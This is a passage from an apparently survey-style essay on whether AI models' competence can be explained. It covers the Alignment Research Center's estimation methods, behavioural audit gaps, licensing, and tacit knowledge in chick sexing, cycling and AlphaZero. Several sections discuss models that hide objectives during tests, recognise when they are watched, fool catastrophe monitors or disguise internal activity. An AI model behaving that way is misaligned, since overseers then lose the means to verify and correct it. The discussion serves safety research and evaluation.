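The pattern of NOT gates is hardly worth describing on its own. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half. The last gate outputs true if either half does, so its output is always true.

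This method also gives a rule for when a list counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised some facts, and no other account of its answers has a lower total, the Center accepts a lookup table as the explanation. The arbitrary facts in the balloon argument can then be explained by listing them. This generous standard makes it much easier to believe that every competence has an explanation, but it is less useful to a reader who hoped to understand the model.

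### Predicting a network without running it

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on a random sample of inputs. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) conjectures that for every kind of network, there is another method that is at least as accurate in the same computing time. This method would estimate the average from the network's weights and an explanation that is roughly the same size as the weights or smaller.

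The method must not assume that a network will behave on unchecked inputs as it did on checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. The Center's method would count those hundred outputs and draw no conclusion about the rest, unless the explanation gave a reason to. This restriction is meant for models that might behave well only when someone is checking.

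In 2025 the Center reported methods that could compete with sampling on several problems in pure mathematics, and partial progress on a two-layer network with a trained second layer. The main result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues beat sampling on simple networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with statistics that describe the inputs as a whole, such as averages and how strongly pairs of values vary together. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes these statistics, without running any input through the network. Tracking more of these statistics makes the method more accurate on wide networks.

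Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of sufficiently wide layers, the method can reach a given high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but they also tested the method on a more common type with 256 neurons per layer. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

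The method did particularly well on rare events. When the computing budget allows about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. Wu and colleagues' method had an error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, with a similar budget.

These results show that people can predict a network's behavior from its weights when the weights are random, but such a network has learned nothing, so it has no competence to explain. The hard part is to do the same for what training adds. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the group doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". It also describes a possible obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from watching what it does.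 If a network's weights were scrambled like this, its competence would have an explanation that nobody could recover from the weights. The Center therefore plans to build its explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it forms.

Christiano is confident that explanations exist, but less confident that people can find them with reasonable effort. He thinks it is more likely than not that explaining a behaviour is much harder than training a model to produce it. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

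### Explanations that no person can read

The main objection to the Alignment Research Center's programme is that its explanations may be useless to people. The Center accepts this. It expects neural networks to contain structures far too complex for humans to understand fully, and says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so that only an algorithm would read it. The Center's claims could therefore all be true even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle, which is about what humans can understand, is false. They are also compatible with the view of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who say only that a full account would be too long for a person to work with.

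Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it lets someone do, such as predict the network's behaviour, and the Center hopes to give an algorithm that ability. Someone could fairly object that an explanation nobody understands is no explanation, but whether to call the result an explanation is mostly a question of words. The result matters for safety only if developers can learn something from it that they can't learn from testing.

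An explanation might help make a model safer even if nobody reads it, as one of the Center's examples shows. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds on one in a million inputs. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10^18, and developers would need about 10^18 random tests to measure it. An algorithm given an explanation that identifies the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, using about three million tests. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate without ever having seen a catastrophe.

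The estimate is right only if the conditions are independent. If all three held whenever the model concluded that nobody was watching, and it concluded this once in a million inputs, catastrophes would be a trillion times more common than estimated. In a heuristic explanation, conditions are treated as independent until someone finds a connection, so the search for an explanation would have to uncover this hidden one. A contributor to the online discussion *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that it would do so reliably, because the search is for reasons why a model performs well, and a secret plan may have nothing to do with that. Someone at the Center replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

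Developers would also need a program that recognises catastrophes. The Center suggests building it from existing AI models that carefully investigate each output, but notes that a more capable model might learn to fool it. In that case, even a perfect estimate would measure only how often the program reports a catastrophe.

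## What the different sides conclude for safety

People who agree that nobody can explain a large AI model still disagree about what to do with it. Cheng, who thinks nobody will ever explain a model's most valuable abilities, wants people to constrain the model from outside. Amodei wants people to develop better tools for looking inside models before the models become too powerful. Others see nothing new in the situation, since hospitals and courts already rely on people whose thinking nobody can inspect. The dispute is mostly about how much a record of good behaviour can show, and whether any other evidence could show more.

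### Licensing a particular use

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that regulators should not make an explanation of a model the deciding condition for its use. The paper accepts that evidence from inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss. But knowing how a model produces its answers does not settle who watches for errors, who is responsible for them, or how a patient can appeal. People can also check some answers without knowing how the model produced them, for example by using a computer to verify a mathematical proof.

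The paper proposes that authorities license particular uses of a model rather than the model itself, because a model that does well at one task can do badly at a similar one. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex management problem correctly. The consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, so current models may well do better on that problem. Even so, GPT-4's success on the other tasks would have misled anyone who took it as a guide to this one.

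A licensed use would have to meet six conditions:

- The system stays within a defined area of work.
- Someone independent can check its outputs.
- Someone monitors it for failures after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible for it.
- The people it affects can get reasons and appeal.
- The operator has decided in advance what would lead them to restrict or withdraw it.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score decides the result. Excellent test results therefore can't make up for a missing appeals process.

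The paper defends this scheme on the grounds that societies have long managed expertise they could not inspect. But none of the five existing areas it rates, which include medicine, credit and criminal justice, gets the top rating on all six conditions. A review of 692 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved found prospective studies of performance after release for only 62. The scheme may still be good, but existing practice supports it less than the paper suggests.

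*The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But it argues that detecting a problem does not fix it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations better than the model's answers reflected them, by 53 percentage points. Detection would still be enough for a regulator to refuse a licence, since the regulator doesn't need to fix the model.

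### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium for decades without being sure why it steadies mood. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes the argument, made in defence of opaque medical AI, that much of medicine is like this and that findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

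Some of those theories have hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed they were wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early after participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not.

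These cases show that people can establish that a treatment works without knowing why, and that a plausible mechanism is no substitute for a trial. They help less in judging how far a trial's result carries over to new conditions. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere and acts on bodies with much the same chemistry. The same review quotes a rebuttal that a machine-learning model may do much worse "even if it is used in another hospital in the same city", because the data there differ. Developers also replace their models often, so the version that passed the trial may not be the one in use a year later. A general-purpose language model also has a much wider range of effects than a pill, since it can do something different with every prompt.

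### Reliability without transparency

Some philosophers have tried to say exactly when people may trust a process they can't follow. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposed computational reliabilism, a theory for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended it to machine learning. On this theory, a person who doesn't know how an algorithm works is still justified in believing its output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time.

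Durán says that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up, and is "not merely a matter of track record". Some of the evidence for it is technical performance, such as error rates and validation against other data. Evidence also comes from the expert knowledge built into the algorithm, and from a wider community that repeats the tests and argues about the results.

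To show why good scores are not enough, Durán describes a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks that nobody would be justified in calling a stranger a criminal on this basis, because the system ignores everything known about crime, including the laws that define it. This is a good reason not to trust scores alone, but it doesn't show that transparency is useless. Finding out which facial features the network relied on might also have exposed the mistake, and Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanation could say so.

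Another of Durán's examples is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive. Checking more predictions against the same hospital records could not have revealed this danger, because the predictions matched the records, so someone had to ask why asthma appeared to be protective.

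Computational reliabilism is less helpful for the most serious risks. An algorithm that is right 99.9% of the time counts as reliable even if the remaining 0.1% includes a disaster. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict, and accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgments in South Korea and Denmark.

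### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no record of behaviour, however carefully checked, can support some of the claims that laws now require developers to make. They agree that tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias is within certain limits. But tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during every test leaves the same record as a model without a hidden objective.

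They call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They rank access to a model on five levels: its behaviour alone, its documentation, partial access to its internals, full access to its internals, and access for inspectors embedded by the state. For each law or guideline, the "audit gap" is the distance between the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes and the level that independent evaluators can normally get.

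Seth and Sankarapu's inventory covers 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. Each of the seven they discuss most closely has a gap for at least one of its claims. California's SB-53, for example, kept the claims about catastrophic risk from the bill it replaced but dropped the requirement that outside parties assess safety. Singapore's AI Verify programme comes closest to closing the gap, because much of what it calls for is testable. These ratings depend partly on judgment, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts, so the general pattern deserves more weight than any single rating.

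The argument about hidden objectives is sound, but it depends on tests being incomplete. A hidden objective becomes dangerous when a model behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, and to do this on purpose, the model has to be able to tell when it is being tested. The value of a good test record therefore depends partly on how well real models can recognize tests.

Critics might reply that regulators accept test evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products must handle. Nobody has established similar limits on what a general-purpose model might encounter or do.

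One proposal is a voluntary trial in which developers add evidence from inside the model to their test results. A developer would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. It would also disable parts of the model to see which ones a behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. Outside evaluators would repeat these analyses in a sealed computing environment, without taking the weights with them.

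The trial would not close the worst part of the gap, because it covers only claims that evaluators can check on a set of examples, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. Evaluators cannot check for the absence of a hidden objective this way. Seth and Sankarapu admit that interpretability is too immature to close the gap on its own. They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. If the trial fails, they want governments to demand only claims that developers can support. That advice is sound even if the rest of the proposal is not, because developers who are legally required to provide an impossible proof will submit paperwork that doesn't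 prove the claim.

### Combining several weak checks

Some interpretability researchers who have turned to more pragmatic approaches once saw internal evidence as the only reliable way to catch a deceptive model, but now doubt it will ever be reliable by itself. They think people who distrust behavioural tests have failed to hold interpretability to the same standard. The tools for separating a network's overlapping features make errors. A researcher who finds no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there was none to find or the search missed it. A very capable model might also learn to disguise its internal activity.

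Researchers who take this view expect neither kind of evidence to give high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for systems far more intelligent than people. They accept that a breakthrough could change this, perhaps one made by AI systems doing the research. Until then, they want developers to combine many imperfect checks, with internal evidence as one of them. One model can read another's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Testers can put the same question to many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, or stage a tempting chance to misbehave. They can also edit a model's reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested.

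The benefit of combining checks depends on whether they miss the same models. If each of three checks misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time when their misses are independent, but 20% of the time when they all miss the same models. A model that recognised tests might pass several behavioural checks at once, and the best reason to add internal evidence is that it might catch models those checks miss. Even with independent misses, though, the three checks together catch only 99.2% of dangerous models, short of the 99.9% standard.

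The approach is more convincing for the next few generations of models than for superintelligent ones. Weaker systems are probably easier to catch, and making deception harder and riskier for them is useful even without a guarantee. Someone still has to decide how much assurance is enough, and a long list of checks can easily reassure people more than it should.

### Whether a model is like a surgeon

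*The Open-Box Fallacy* points out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's mind before licensing her to operate. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues more broadly that people hold machines to a double standard. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and officials can't meet that standard either, because the reasons they give may not be what moved them. People can get similarly useful reasons for a machine's decision. For example, an insurer could use its model to tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes of the decision,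 not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a possible reason for the double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

This is a good argument against demanding a complete technical explanation for every refused loan. But it concerns what a person is owed after a decision, and safety also depends on what a system will do in situations nobody has seen. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally transparent, but replies that they are opaque in different ways. The hidden processes behind human decisions are similar from person to person, and people have had a long time to observe their results. AI systems change quickly, and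 developers build them with different data and goals. Hill would be just as wary of new kinds of humans who varied that much, so the objection is not a prejudice against machines.

Hill calls human opacity "safe", which is an overstatement given that people wage wars, though the worst things people do are at least familiar. Hill's argument also supports only a weaker conclusion, that trusting a model requires more evidence than trusting a person. Some of that evidence could come from testing rather than transparency.

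A surgeon's licence depends on much more than her record of operations. Examiners can learn a lot from a few hundred questions because they know how people learn and which mistakes tend to go together. They can't make the same inferences about a model with much confidence. Models learn from human writing and often give human-sounding answers, but they can reach those answers by unfamiliar procedures, as Claude does when it adds numbers.

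A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, so colleagues have some chance of noticing a problem before she has harmed many people. Other surgeons are unlikely to share her exact faults. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, and they can act in thousands of places at once. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, but a court decides few cases and publishes its reasons. Scale does have an advantage for safety, because a widely used model can produce more cases in a day than a surgeon sees in a lifetime. Testers can also run the model on the same case as often as they like.

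A surgeon has a reason to be careful because she could lose her licence or be sued. A model has no licence or money to lose, though the company that deploys it does. Liability gives that company a reason to look for faults, but it doesn't help the company find them, and no company could compensate people for a large enough catastrophe. Training can reward a model for the wrong thing, which Zerilli and colleagues overlook when they say that machines don't need incentives to be careful because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. *The Open-Box Fallacy* itself cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

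Hospitals have long experience with surgeons, and senior colleagues supervise each new surgeon for years. A new AI model can reach millions of users after a few months of testing. Its predecessor's record is some help, but the two models have different weights.

A licensing system modelled on medicine is much better suited to catching an AI model's mistakes than to catching deliberate deception. Exams and patient outcomes are mainly useful for finding surgeons who operate badly. Nobody tests surgeons for secret plans to harm their patients. Patients accept this because they know very few people have such plans, but nobody knows how common hidden objectives are, or will become, among AI models.

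## Whether skill that cannot be put into words can still be explained

Arguments that a model's competence is inexplicable often start from human skill. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the example of the driver, and Cheng uses the butcher. Writers usually trace the idea that people have skills they cannot put into words to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. They can ride even if they have no idea how they do it, or a completely wrong idea.

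In 1958, Polanyi published a rule for keeping a bicycle upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. The turn balances the lean if its radius is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of lean, and a slightly tighter turn brings the bicycle upright. For a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 18 km/h and 7 metres at 9 km/h. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't help them, because nobody can measure the lean, calculate the radius and turn the handlebars in time.

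So riders can't state the rule, and hearing it doesn't teach anyone to ride. But Polanyi did state it, which makes cycling an odd example of something inexplicable. The rule is still only part of an explanation, because it describes the turn a rider has to make but not how the rider's brain senses the lean and controls the arms.

### Rules that nobody consults

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that skill can't consist of consulting rules. Suppose a chess player could play intelligently only by first thinking of the right rule and then applying it. People can also choose and apply rules well or badly, so the player would need a second rule for choosing the first, a third for choosing the second, and so on, and would never make a move. At some point the player must act intelligently without consulting a rule.

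This regress is a good argument against one account of what goes on in a player's head, but it doesn't rule out that someone else could describe what the player's brain does. A computer's circuits also carry out basic instructions without looking up how, and engineers can explain the circuits.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, people who can ride a bicycle know that a certain way of riding is a way for them to ride. But they know this in a practical manner, and may be able to express it only by riding and saying "like this". Ryle and his critics disagree about what kind of knowledge the rider has, but neither view settles whether a scientist could describe it.

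The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s, developed the point into a theory of expertise with his brother Stuart. A learner driver follows simple rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, the driver starts to respond to the situation, such as the sound of the engine, and an expert just sees what to do. Hubert thought that experts who are pressed for their rules give the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

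This plausibly explains why interviews with experts disappoint, but it is a weaker argument against explanation because it relies on what expertise feels like. People aren't aware of following a procedure when they recognise a friend either, yet the recordings from macaques showed a good deal about how face-selective cells tell one face from another.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in 2010:

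- **Relational:** people could state it but don't, perhaps because it is a secret or because they don't realise that the listener lacks it.
- **Somatic:** it depends on how human bodies and brains work, as balancing on a bicycle does.
- **Collective:** it belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Cycling in traffic takes this kind of knowledge, because a cyclist has to judge what drivers in that city will tolerate.

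Only the third kind looks hard to explain in principle. Cheng reports Collins's view that physics can fully explain cycling, an example of the second kind, and that people just can't calculate fast enough to use the rules. Cheng disagrees, but the short equation for the turn already covers three interdependent variables.

Collective knowledge is hard to write down as rules because customs vary with the situation and keep changing. A trained model is easier to study than a society in one respect, because its weights, and so whatever it has learned about manners, stay the same until someone changes them. Researchers can examine that knowledge for as long as they like, though there may be a great deal of it.

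### Fodor's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most direct answer to arguments of this kind in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He discusses tying shoelaces, which most adults can do but few can describe. He imagines a little man in the head who looks up the instructions for tying shoes and carries them out. The little man is a placeholder for mental faculties, and Fodor admits that he knows of no correct theory of these. The instructions explain the behaviour, and a psychologist might discover them even if the person can't recite them.

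Ryle's regress doesn't refute a theory like this, because the instructions end in elementary operations that the nervous system performs without following further instructions, as a computer's circuits do.

Fodor also made the bolder claim that if the best simulation of a person's behaviour uses certain rules, the person tacitly knows those rules. But different procedures can produce the same behaviour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and nobody thinks that Kasparov chose his moves that way. A program that matches an expert may therefore explain nothing about the expert. This objection does not affect Fodor's first point, but that point shows only that an explanation is possible. Whether researchers can find one depends on the skill.

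### How to tell a male chick from a female

Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, because egg producers have no use for the males. Professional chick sexers look at each bird for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide, saying they just look and see.

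Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied visual recognition, looked on and off for almost twenty years at published pictures of chicks' genitals without working out how to tell the sexes apart. He then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once Biederman and his colleague Margaret Shiffrar knew where to look, they saw that a structure the size of a pinhead was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

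Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether this simple rule was enough. They asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Some then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look, with the male shape compared to a ball or a watermelon. All 36 sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professional sexers also sorted them.

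| Group | Correct on first try | Correct on second try |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not retested |

The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the novices read the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. The higher correlation matters more than the rise in accuracy because it suggests that the novices had started to use much the same information as the professionals, rather than some other method that works.

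The novices did not become better sexers than the professionals, who averaged over 99% accuracy at work. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can squeeze it gently to make the shape clearer. Some sexers could also already put part of the skill into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of them remembered seeing a diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

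The rule does not account for the last few per cent of accuracy. Sexers said they reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but needed two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types in which the usual shape is hard to see. One hatchery in the 1960s paid 1 cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 95% accuracy would have lost 80 cents on every hundred birds, while one with 99.4% accuracy would have earned about 78 cents.

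This is a small version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases. A short explanation covers most chicks, but whether the sexer makes any money depends on the exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested printing an album of the rare types, so the exceptions could be described, but at greater length.

### How to catch a fly ball

Baseball outfielders run to where a high ball will land, but usually can't say how they know where to go. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that they would not need to know in advance where the ball will land. Let *α* be the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, and air resistance is small enough to ignore, tan *α* rises at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front.

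The table shows tan *α* for a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 80 metres from the batter.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres (too close) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 80 metres (the right place) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 90 metres (too far back) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A fielder can therefore get to the ball by running so that the rise stays steady, without calculating where it will land. In the 1990s, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people running to catch balls and found that they kept the rise close to steady. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a different rule in 1995, in which fielders run so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line. Researchers have since argued about which rule fits better, and they can test the rules by measuring how people run, without relying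 much on what the fielders say.

Chick sexing and catching show that some skills people cannot put into words can still be explained. But they are poor evidence about how many broad skills, such as writing well or running a company, have similarly neat explanations. Both are narrow skills in which anyone can check whether the person got it right. Researchers also tend to choose skills they have some hope of explaining, and success stories are easier to publish.

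### Why expert systems fell short

The history of expert systems gives more support to Polanyi and Dreyfus, although some of the programs engineers built from the 1970s onwards worked well. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN from several hundred rules about infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its recommended treatments acceptable slightly more often than those of Stanford's own experts. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together.

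But the method did not spread to most expert work. Interviewing experts was slow, and they left out much of what they knew. XCON grew to thousands of rules, which Digital had to keep revising as its products changed. Such programs also tended to fail badly on problems just outside their field. Companies lost interest by the early 1990s, and AI researchers later had far more success with networks that learned from examples.

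This history can't support Cheng's proof, because the failures were in interviewing experts and maintaining rules by hand. Biederman and Shiffrar also began by interviewing an expert, Carlson, and called their work an expert systems analysis. They succeeded because they asked him where he looked and then examined the pictures themselves, so he never had to state the rule.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared interviewing expert maths tutors with analysing their replies as ways to learn how they respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four such tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 tutoring conversations, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They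 then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group a different guide or none, and had GPT-4o rate their replies to pupils from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below. With the guide that GPT-4o drew from the conversations, they did about as well as the experts. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations helped no more than the one from the interviews, so the examples of expert behaviour mattered.

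The title claims too much, though. Nearly all the advantage over the interview guide was in how caring the replies were, and there was no clear difference in usefulness. The interviewed tutors had also mentioned encouraging the pupil, but their guide lists it as one of ten possible strategies, while GPT-4o's guide has one step for acknowledging the pupil's effort and another for positive reinforcement. The experts may have told the interviewers enough, but in a form that novices found hard to use. Cho and colleagues also used the same model to write the guide and score the replies, although they compared its ratings with those of human tutors. And a guide can help novices without describing how experts think.

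### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which does not depend on what the model can put into words. A system tacitly knows a rule, in this sense, if nobody wrote the rule into it but a single structure inside it makes it follow the rule.

Two networks might both answer "Paris" whenever a sentence asks where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised the answer to each sentence separately. The other processes all the sentences through a single structure that links the tower to Paris, and only this one has tacit knowledge. Even if their answers are identical, researchers can tell the networks apart by changing something inside them. Altering the shared structure changes every answer about the tower, whereas altering one memorised link changes only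 one answer. This test deals with the objection to Fodor's bolder claim, which was that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised that objection against similar claims about grammar.

Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, inputs with the same meaning must produce their outputs through a common cause, and those inputs must share some property that leads the network to treat them alike. He thought neural networks failed the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations only have to be similar. Language models represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, which can be enough for the model to process them through the same mechanism.

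Most of the evidence that real models meet the second condition comes from experiments on GPT-J, an early language model, that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They found which parts of the model mattered for a given fact by scrambling its activations and then restoring them piece by piece until the right answer came back. They then edited the weights in those parts, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and mostly kept its other facts.

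Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't change the answers to reworded questions, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the restoring method may not show the best place to change a fact. Meng's results are good evidence that something inside the model links many questions to one fact, but weaker evidence about where in the model that link is.

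Budding then separates two reasons for calling knowledge tacit. People may need special tools and a lot of interpretation to find it, or the underlying structure may be impossible to describe meaningfully, even in principle. The Eiffel Tower edits are an example of the first. The second would make a competence inexplicable in the strongest sense, but a failed attempt at description can't establish it because, as Budding notes, a structure that everyday words don't fit may still be describable in specialist vocabulary.

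### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network nevertheless represents many of the concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found the concepts that they taught to the four grandmasters in four steps:

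1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two at every step, and treated this direction as a possible concept.
3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions of this kind, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. They kept concepts that this version could learn.
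4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original number. Many of the removed candidates were probably already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't mean that people could never learn them.

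Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, trying four puzzles for each, studying AlphaZero's solutions, and then trying new puzzles of the same kind. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

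The grandmasters' gains were uneven. One went from solving 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

With only four puzzles per concept, any single result could easily be due to chance, including the lack of improvement on five concepts. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The study is promising, but a larger one would be needed to show that people can reliably learn concepts from AlphaZero.

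The method produces a list of numbers and some example positions for each concept, with no written description. Schut and colleagues tried to describe a few concepts, and said it was not immediately clear what the examples of the one behind the bishop move had in common. If the grandmasters did learn that concept, they learned it by seeing cases and finding out the right answer, much as an apprentice chick sexer does. They would then have acquired some of AlphaZero's tacit knowledge without anyone making it explicit.

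That is useful to a chess player but much less useful for safety. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well people could predict the program. After training, some of the best players in the world were still wrong about half the time on the kind of puzzle they had just studied. They also couldn't pass on what they had learned as a rule that someone else could check.

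### Which sense of "inexplicable" this supports

The argument from tacit knowledge supports only the first sense of "inexplicable", that the possessor of a skill can't state how it does the task. Supporting any of the stronger senses would require showing that outside observers must also fail to explain the skill. The sexers' rare types suggest that some explanations will be long, and the unnamed chess concepts suggest that some will need new vocabulary. But neither follows from a skill being tacit, since a skill can have a long explanation even if its possessor can recite all of it. The lesson to take from Polanyi is that asking experts how they do a task is often a poor way to find out.

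## Whether people and models report the real reasons for what they do

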